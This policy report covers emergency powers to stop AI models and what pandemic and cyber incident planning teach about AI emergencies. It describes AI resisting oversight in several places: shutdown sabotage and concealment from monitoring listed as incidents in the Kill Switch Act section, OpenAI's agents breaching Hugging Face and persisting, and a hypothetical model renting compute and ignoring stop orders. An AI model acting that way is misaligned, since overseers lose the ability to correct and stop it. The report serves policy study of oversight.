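The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, contained the nearest thing to a last-resort power for AI in the debates of 2025–26. The bill brings large data centres under cyber-security regulation and lets the technology secretary direct regulated organisations to act when national security requires it. Ministers could use this power to make a data centre protect its systems. But the power was designed for threats to network security, so it is unclear whether ministers could use it to shut down a model that works as its developer intended.

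### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act was written for general-purpose AI. It lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

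The Commission can use this power before anyone has been hurt. To require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". Under the article, a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, although a court would expect evidence that it was.

Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

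Of the existing powers, this one is on paper the best fit for a capability jump. But the European Commission has few testers of its own, so gathering the evidence may take longer than issuing the request. The power also concerns models on the European market, so it is weaker against a model that an American company uses only internally.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the US government its own power to shut down AI systems. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that escapes human control.

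The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to take any of these steps. The response would have to be proportionate. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

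The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. If an hour on one chip costs $2, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the price halved, a model would need twice as many operations to be covered.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Such an incident can be any of the following:

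- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage;
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from monitoring;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Like California's SB 53, the bill would not cover a dangerous skill in a model that followed instructions. But the fourth kind of incident includes a model changing a safety restriction without permission, even if nobody is harmed.

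It also excludes events that happen during "structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, but the breach began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that the agents had left the test when they attacked another company. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its role in the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

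A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to reply. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. An order would have no expiry date, and although the bill requires a report to Congress, it sets no deadline for it.

### The bills of late 2026 and California's plan

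Other proposals would let officials act before anything had gone wrong.

| Proposal | Who would decide | When they could act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce secretary | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Sponsor has released a revised version |
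| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| California's recommendations | The state | In an emergency | Needs a new law |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, which would cover a model nobody outside the company had seen. The commerce secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, which suits the first days of a leap, when evidence is limited.

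Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" alongside safety rules and civil penalties. States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

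*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rated the draft SAFE AI Act above the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. For more than a year, the government could therefore have the power to stop a model but lack the new evaluators who are supposed to tell it when to use that power.

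California's plan came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for state safety standards, independent checks throughout a model's life and the authority to order an immediate shutdown. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified. The recommendations also include wider incident reporting but set no new deadlines, so the ones in SB 53 still stand. The AI Kill Switch Act would set the same basic limit as SB 53, 15 days.

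The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Unlike most of these proposals, a cap could prevent a leap instead of reacting to one. But if the law defined recursive self-improvement that way, a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step without really checking it.

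The SAFE AI Act takes a similar idea further. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to build a model, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power a company uses for automated research, would be easier to enforce than limits on capability growth, because officials can check computing records while the work is under way but can measure a rise in capability only after it has happened.

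None of these proposals was law in early December. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill as H.R. 9917, and Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the year. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. California's plan also needs legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on it, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The same article criticizes both California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for lacking a measurable test.

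Senate negotiators discussed a draft bill that would create a separate power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would also override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, California could lose its shutdown power before ever using it.

### What an order cannot reach

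A shutdown order works best against a company with offices, money and customers in the country that issues it. A developer in Beijing with no American business can ignore an order from the US homeland security secretary. Governments could tell their own app stores, cloud companies and internet providers to block a foreign model, which would stop most ordinary users. But the hackers the order is meant to stop could easily get around the block.

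Open-weight models are even harder to shut down, because copies keep running whatever happens to the developer. An order could slow new downloads by making a hosting site delete the files, but it would not help officials find the copies already on private computers. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly leaves this problem unaddressed, because it covers companies that offer models through a hosted service or something similar. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside it unless CISA changed the definition. Lieu said in August that the urgent concern was closed models that were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before a developer published the weights, because it also covers development.

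Even when an order works, it may harm people who depend on the model. A hospital might unknowingly use it to sort test results if its software vendor hasn't disclosed which model the product runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider this risk when they write the rules, and suggests moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Fable 5's customers could switch in June because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations record what would break if a model disappeared and then rehearse losing it.

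During a hacking emergency, an order that withdrew a model from everyone could leave hospitals less safe if attackers were using an open-weight rival. Defenders such as the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse may be among those who lose most. A better order would let approved defenders keep their access, as the partial restoration of Mythos 5 did in June.

Free-speech claims could also delay or defeat an order in the United States. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Publishing a model's weights is partly similar, although people cannot read weights as they read code. A ban on publication would also look like a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow such orders.

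The claim is weaker when the order concerns a service and what it can do. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned, accepting the government's concern about data on 170 million Americans. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An order that stops a model from writing attack software would therefore be easier to defend than one that shuts down a chatbot altogether, because people could still use the chatbot to discuss politics, medicine or the order itself.

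### Would emergency powers invite abuse?

American emergency powers are worrying because emergencies can be hard to end. The National Emergencies Act was supposed to end permanent emergencies, but the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years because presidents kept renewing it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. President Trump did so in 2019, after both chambers voted to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

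AI gives a government particular reasons to misuse such a power. Millions of people get news and advice from chatbots, so a leader who could shut one down before an election would have a new means of censorship. An order might also remove a model from the public but leave it with the intelligence agencies, giving the state sole use of the strongest hacking tool in the country. Section 706 and the Civil Contingencies Act both allow a government to take over facilities, not just shut them down.

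Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026 shows a real danger that officials could use an emergency law to remove AI safeguards. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove limits on military use of its models. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the department's blacklisting of Anthropic, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism.

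The best reply is that governments can act in an emergency even without an emergency law, as the export order against Fable 5 showed. A dedicated law can specify who decides, on what evidence and for how long, and courts can hold officials to it. But this argument supports only a narrow law, since a vague one could leave companies with less protection than they have now.

Britain's Act has the strongest time limits. Its seven-day rule requires ministers to win a vote soon after they act, and its 30-day limit requires them to start again. The AI Kill Switch Act has neither limit, and the first appeal goes to the secretary who issued the order. Adding a 14-day expiry date and a hearing before a judge within a week would fix much of this without slowing the first response. Banning government agencies from using a suspended model, except to test it, would remove one temptation to prolong an order.

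The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested in 2004 that each renewal of a state of emergency should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising in steps to 80 per cent. This would make it hard for a governing party to extend its own powers indefinitely, but it would also let a small minority end a justified state of emergency, which could be dangerous if the threat were still growing.

Another option is to let only one agency issue such orders. One agency is easier to watch than several, but if it is slow or too close to the companies, nobody else can step in. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines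 its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was.

Most of these safeguards depend on people being willing to use them. A legislature may approve whatever a popular leader asks for, and a judge who sees only classified evidence may defer to the officials who chose it. An expiry date is more reliable because the order ends if nobody acts, provided that the government has to produce new evidence to replace the order.

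## What does pandemic planning teach?

A government can have plans and legal powers and still respond badly to an emergency. Covid-19 is the best-documented test of this, because many countries had written pandemic plans and rehearsed them shortly before facing a fast-moving, uncertain threat. In 2019, experts rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both had recently run exercises that exposed serious gaps, many of which were still open when the virus arrived.

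### Britain's exercises

Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic, took place on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency-planning groups and six prisons took part, mostly from their usual desks. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) describes the exercise's scenario, set in the seventh week of a pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

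Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some organisations named in the 2011 national flu strategy no longer existed. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope.

The government set up a board in March 2017 to fix these problems by early 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, the government had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons, partly addressed six and was still working on the other eight, according to an internal tally published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In public, the UK government's *Annex A* stated that actions on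 all 22 had been "taken forward", which can be true of actions that are unfinished.

The finished work was useful. A draft flu bill became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, and researchers could quickly begin surveying the public because the government had signed contracts with them in advance.

Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, used a scenario with 50 confirmed cases of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease that had recently spread through South Korean hospitals. Participants discussed quarantine and asked for a paper on South Korea's response. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, found that the health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone and that the paper was never produced (Hallett 2024, *Module 1*). Local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022. South Korea had expanded its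 testing network after MERS and identified Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020.

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planning for flu was reasonable because it was the most predictable threat. The larger mistake was that no exercise tested how to stop a new disease from spreading across the country. Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of the outbreak, so nobody practised recognising or containing it.

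### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in four stages between January and August 2019, according to a City of Chicago presentation (2019). The invented virus was a bird flu that began in China and spread with tourists. By the time officials in the scenario declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft assessment put the deaths at 586,000.

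HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identified problems with the department's legal authority, funding and planning. Participants were also unsure which agency was responsible for what. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the administration did little to act on many of the lessons.

The final report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. Five months was enough time to settle who would lead, though not to build mask factories. Yet in March 2020, in the middle of the crisis, the White House moved the lead from HHS to the federal disaster agency.

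### The WHO's test for an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response. The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts.

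Countries have to report suspicious events well before that point. A government asks four questions about an event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It does not have to know the cause or wait for deaths. California's AI law, by contrast, mostly requires a report only after somebody has been hurt. A rule like the WHO's would arguably have covered Claude Mythos Preview before its release, since the model's hacking skill was both serious and unexpected.

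The table counts days from 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

| Day | Date in 2020 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 | 22–23 January | The WHO's committee meets and is divided; no declaration |
| 30 | 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 71 | 11 March | The WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 76 | 16 March | Britain advises people to avoid unnecessary contact |
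| 83 | 23 March | Britain orders people to stay at home |

An independent panel later found that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did. But that delay mattered less than the weeks that followed, when many governments waited to see what would happen. Several acted only after the WHO used the word "pandemic", which had no legal force under the regulations at the time.

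In 2024 the WHO's member states added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and also needs rapid action across whole governments and societies. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The WHO could therefore declare one before hospitals were full. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The WHO can still only recommend measures, so a government that ignored its alarm in January 2020 could ignore this one too.

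### Britain's lost month

British officials heard about the Covid-19 outbreak almost at once. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces a New Year email in which England's deputy chief medical officer told the chair of an advisory group that officials were tracking it. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse soon warned of "a very significant likelihood of this going global" and advised planning for it, according to evidence heard by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

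The government was slow to act on these warnings. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* called February 2020 "a lost month" and the whole response "too little, too late". Ministers had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that too few tests were available to show how far the virus had spread.

Modelling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a fall of 48 per cent. Hallett also thought that if the milder measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Nobody can check either claim directly, but both suggest that waiting for certainty can leave a government with only drastic options.

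None of the United Kingdom's four governments had planned for a lockdown or worked out how to end one. The US order against Claude Fable 5 had a similar weakness, because officials disagreed about when to lift it.

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries. The index scored each country out of 100, using 140 questions about matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and health services. The United States scored 83.5 and Britain 77.9, against an average of 40.2.

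In 2020 Aitken and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Infection* that countries with higher preparedness scores had more Covid-19 cases and deaths. A larger study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust, both in government and in other people, was associated with lower infection rates. If the link is causal, raising every country's trust in government to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 13 per cent of infections, and doing the same for people's trust in one another might have prevented 40 per cent.

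Supporters of the index replied that these comparisons were unfair to high-scoring countries, which tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Global Health*), some of whom had helped to create the index, used estimates of excess deaths adjusted for age and found that countries with higher scores did better (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). But the result disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths.

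The evidence is too mixed to show either that preparation was useless or that a high score protected anyone. The index mainly measured the resources a country had, such as laboratories, and these could not ensure that its leaders acted early. A similar index for AI would probably place the United States and Britain near the top because of their testing institutes, but it would be a poor guide to whether their leaders would use the test results.

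### What worked

The clearest success was the speed of vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and a volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's vaccine 65 days later. US regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after the genome appeared, whereas a new vaccine usually takes years to develop.

Both vaccines used a platform, a production method that stays much the same while scientists swap in the genetic code of a new virus. Researchers had worked on the platform for years. Scientists had also learned from work on MERS how to stabilise the spike protein, the part of a coronavirus that these vaccines train the body to recognise.

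Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, added money and organisation. It supported six vaccines using three technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. The government also paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised the vaccine.

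This approach risked public money but kept the large safety trials. Regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then, partly because local health departments had little money or time to prepare.

In an AI version of Warp Speed, a government would pay in advance for defences that might not be needed. It could keep test networks ready, sign contracts with security companies and fund several ways of finding and repairing software flaws at once. The programme would probably face the same delivery problem, since a hospital without the staff to install a repair would remain vulnerable.

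Health planners now want to respond faster, and the 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) introduces a study of how defence and health agencies could work together to meet that target. AI planners have no agreed target of this kind, such as a maximum number of days between learning that an AI system has a new hacking skill and protecting every hospital against it.

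### How much does a delay cost?

When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, a delay multiplies it by 2^(delay ÷ doubling time). The table applies this formula to Covid-19 and to AI time horizons, which METR found were doubling about every 3.6 months.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Delay | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases | 3 days | 14 days | 25 |
| Covid-19 cases | 5 to 6 days | 14 days | 5 to 7 |
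| AI time horizon | 3.6 months | 14 days | 1.1 |
| AI time horizon | 3.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 |

The second row matters because British advisers at first thought cases were doubling every five or six days, according to the blog julesandjames (2023), which calls this a serious mistake. At that rate, a two-week delay would multiply cases by five to seven. If cases were actually doubling every three days, it would multiply them by 25. The formula also holds only if nobody changes their behaviour. The inquiry's estimate implies that a week's delay roughly doubled deaths in England's first wave, whereas a week of uninterrupted three-day doubling would have multiplied cases by five.

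On these figures, a government has far more time to respond to AI than to a virus, because AI time horizons would take almost 17 months to grow 25-fold. This is a reasonable argument against panic, and it suggests that taking a few extra days to repeat a test will often be worthwhile.

But the comparison may mislead, because it compares a count of sick people with a measure of skill. A steady gain in skill can bring a sudden rise in harm, as in the earlier example of a 32-step attack. A virus also has to pass from person to person, which gives doctors a chance to spot early cases, while a company can release a model to millions of people in an afternoon. A 14-day delay might do almost no harm in an ordinary month and a great deal if it included the release date.

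Unlike a virus, AI developers and attackers can also respond deliberately to policy. A developer might bring forward a launch to beat a new rule, or keep a model just below a threshold. Attackers can choose the hospitals with the weakest defences. However, officials can also telephone a developer and ask it to switch off a model, which they could not do with Covid-19. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter.

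### Which lessons transfer?

| Pandemic lesson | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the repairs that an exercise recommends | Yes | Staff lose interest and move on in any field |
| Rehearse the first days, with several kinds of threat | Yes | The next leap may not involve hacking |
| Draft emergency laws in advance | Yes | Legislatures are slow |
| Report unusual events before anyone is hurt | Yes | Developers see new skills before harm occurs |
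| Pay early for several defences | Partly | Money can speed up repairs, but each organisation must install them |
| Slow the spread to gain time | Partly | A company can limit access to a closed model, but not recall published weights |
| Track the threat by counting cases | Mostly no | A skill may have no victims until someone uses it |
| Close borders and isolate carriers | No | People can copy software anywhere |

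Britain has started to apply some of these lessons to pandemics. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, replaced its 2011 flu strategy. National Health Executive reports that officials will draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with legal options for different kinds of disease. An equivalent bill for AI could include separate options for a hacking tool, a stolen model and a loss of control, so ministers would not have to rely on one broad power for all three.

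Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, also corrected the main fault of Cygnus. Over three days, it covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented enterovirus, according to the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025). The government used early findings in its new strategy but planned to publish the full report only in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise. Hallett had recommended publishing within three months. Several generations of AI models can appear in a year.

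The choice of participants also matters. In two Dutch exercises about bird flu, biomedical and social experts first wrote their advice separately and disagreed about how urgent the outbreak was. Schreijer (2026), in *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps*, found that mixed groups revealed what each side had overlooked, especially about closing schools. The exercises had only 22 and 19 participants, so they cannot show that mixed groups make better decisions. But they suggest that a panel of only AI testers could miss how withdrawing a model would affect a hospital that depends on it.

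Keeping officials on the task may be the hardest lesson to apply. Ebola delayed Cygnus, and preparations for leaving the EU delayed the repairs. Moving people between emergencies is not always wasteful, since the government could later redeploy some of the 15,000 extra staff it had hired for leaving the EU to work on Covid-19. But a senior official told the inquiry that at least 32 events since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. Cullinan (2026) found in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* that by September 2026 many world leaders had little appetite for preparing for the next pandemic. An AI plan that relies on the same small team will probably stall whenever another crisis arrives, unless a few people have no other job and must report to the legislature on what remains unfinished.

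## Could cyber incident plans be used for AI?

Governments respond to serious hacks every year, so their cyber plans get more practice than their pandemic plans, which they rarely get to try out. Most of the AI emergencies of 2026 also involved hacking. The existing cyber plans would work fairly well for an attack carried out with AI. They would work less well for a model that has escaped its operator's control, and they offer almost no help with a dangerous AI capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

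### How the American system works

President Obama created the US system in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). PPD-41 divides the work into "lines of effort" that run at the same time (White House, *Presidential Policy Directive*, 2016).

| Line of effort | Who leads | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Investigate, identify the attackers and disrupt them |
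| Asset response | Homeland Security Department, now through CISA | Help victims protect their systems and find others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Share and analyse what agencies know about the threat |
| Affected entity response | The victim | Keep operating, inform customers and meet legal duties |

A serious incident goes through roughly five steps:

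1. The first agency to learn of it tells the others. PPD-41 says "rapidly" but sets no deadline in hours.
2. Three federal cyber centres, one for each of the first three lines of effort, jointly rate its severity, according to CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.
3. If they rate it 3 or higher, it counts as a "significant cyber incident", and a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group coordinates policy.
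4. Agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to manage the response. Senior national security officials can order one, or any two agencies that regularly sit on the White House committee can request one. PPD-41 requires a group when the incident hits an operator whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.
5. Staff from the lead agencies work with the victim, sometimes at its offices.

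The coordination group has no legal powers of its own. Each agency keeps its own authority, staff and budget.

SecurityWeek and Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describe the six levels of the severity scale.

| Level | Colour | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | An unconfirmed or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public health, national security or the economy |
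| 2 | Yellow | May affect them |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the government's stability or American lives |

The scale gives senior officials a quick sense of how serious an incident is. A former official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had seen agency heads panic over a television headline, while specialists who dealt with hacks every day could be too slow to react.

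Assigning an incident a severity level is harder than understanding what the level means. In *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), University of Maryland researchers criticized PPD-41 for offering no standard method for ranking incidents, so officials might have to improvise each time. CISA does calculate a score for incidents at federal agencies. According to its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, staff consider who the attacker is, which other sectors depend on the victim and how much damage could follow.

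The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, puts PPD-41 into practice. CISA began revising it in 2023 and released a draft on 16 December 2024. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) starts to apply at level 2 and normally comes fully into force at level 3. It covers only the cyber side of an incident, and other plans cover consequences such as a power failure. Comments closed in February 2025, but Matthews still described the revision as a draft in November 2026.

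### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into six categories. The most severe, category 1, is a national cyber emergency, which involves sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. COBR normally coordinates the response to such an emergency. The NCSC handled 204 incidents in the top three categories in the year to August 2025, so its staff get regular practice.

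The EU's member states adopted a new, non-binding cyber crisis blueprint in June 2025. National response teams share technical information, a network of national cyber authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates operations, and ministers take political decisions in the Council. EU law defines a large-scale incident as one that causes more disruption than a single country can handle, or that significantly affects at least two countries. The networks can also discuss potential incidents, so countries could use them to raise an early warning about AI.

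### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds hack shows how quickly the American system can work. In spring 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's widely used network software. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Customers begin to receive the tampered updates |
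| 8 December | The security company FireEye announces that hackers have broken into its own systems |
| 13 December | FireEye names SolarWinds as the route, and CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect the software |
| 16 December | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence office announce a Cyber Unified Coordination Group |
| 19 April 2021 | The White House stands the group down |

Coordination took three days once a private company had discovered the route, but that discovery took almost nine months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022. It found that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with companies had made the response more efficient. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and some agencies had kept too few records for investigators to use.

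President Biden also created a review board in 2021 and told it to start with this hack, but it examined a flaw in the Log4j software instead. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Three AI cases on the American scale

The cases below are invented, and the ratings are judgments about how officials would probably apply the scale.

| Case | Does it count as a cyber incident? | Likely level |
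|---|---|---|
| **Utility attack:** criminals use an AI agent to cut off power to 40,000 homes | Yes | 3 or 4, rising to 5 if the attack threatens a whole region |
| **Escaped model:** a model with access to a company's payment system rents computers for itself and ignores orders to stop | Doubtful | None, or 0 |
| **Unused skill:** a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over most hospital networks | No, although the flaws it exploits may count | None for the skill itself |

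The utility attack fits the system well. The FBI would look for the criminals while CISA helped the power company. CISA said in an alert of 30 November that AI attack tools do not change attackers' tactics or the flaws they target (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The tools let attackers work faster and hit more organisations. PPD-41 allows officials to rate related incidents as a group, so attacks on 30 small utilities could reach level 5 even if none would do so alone. But someone has to notice that the attacks are connected first, and 30 separate reports of level 2 incidents might not alarm anyone.

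The escaped model is harder to classify because PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by its threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. That means somebody might read data they should not see, alter a system, or stop it from working. The model in the example did not break into any system and used only the access its operator had given it. An official could argue that it compromised the integrity of the company's systems by ignoring orders to stop, but that argument would be weak.

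US agencies have recognised this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's limits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cyber incident. One event can be both, but the two are "not coextensive". The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. NIST, NSA and CISA leave work on severity scoring to the future and advise companies to set their own scores.

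When an escaped model hacks somebody, the scale measures the damage to the victim. The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents would probably have received a low rating, because the known damage was small. The scale doesn't measure the agents' persistence, which was more worrying.

PPD-41 also says officials should generally let the affected organisation decide when to inform other companies and the public. This is considerate to a company hacked by criminals, but if a developer loses control of its own model, the same rule could let the company that caused the problem decide when to disclose it.

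Cyber incident plans are hardest to apply to an AI skill that no one has used, because nothing has happened on any network. PPD-41 does let officials treat a flaw in a computer system as an incident if an attacker could exploit it. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would therefore arguably qualify, but a model's ability to find more would not.

This wording can be useful. When researchers disclosed the Log4j flaw in December 2021, CISA ordered federal agencies to act within days, and the review board later said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using the flaw. But that was one flaw in one piece of software. Mythos Preview found thousands within weeks, and officials who rated them one by one would miss the leap in AI capability.

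If officials tried to rate the skill anyway, level 0 would suggest that it was unimportant, and for level 3 they would have to show that harm was likely. Level 2 comes closest, because the skill "may" affect public health or national security. But the same is true of almost every frontier model, so a minister would learn nothing new from the rating. CISA's score would not help much either, because there is no attacker to describe and no victim whose connections to other sectors staff could assess.

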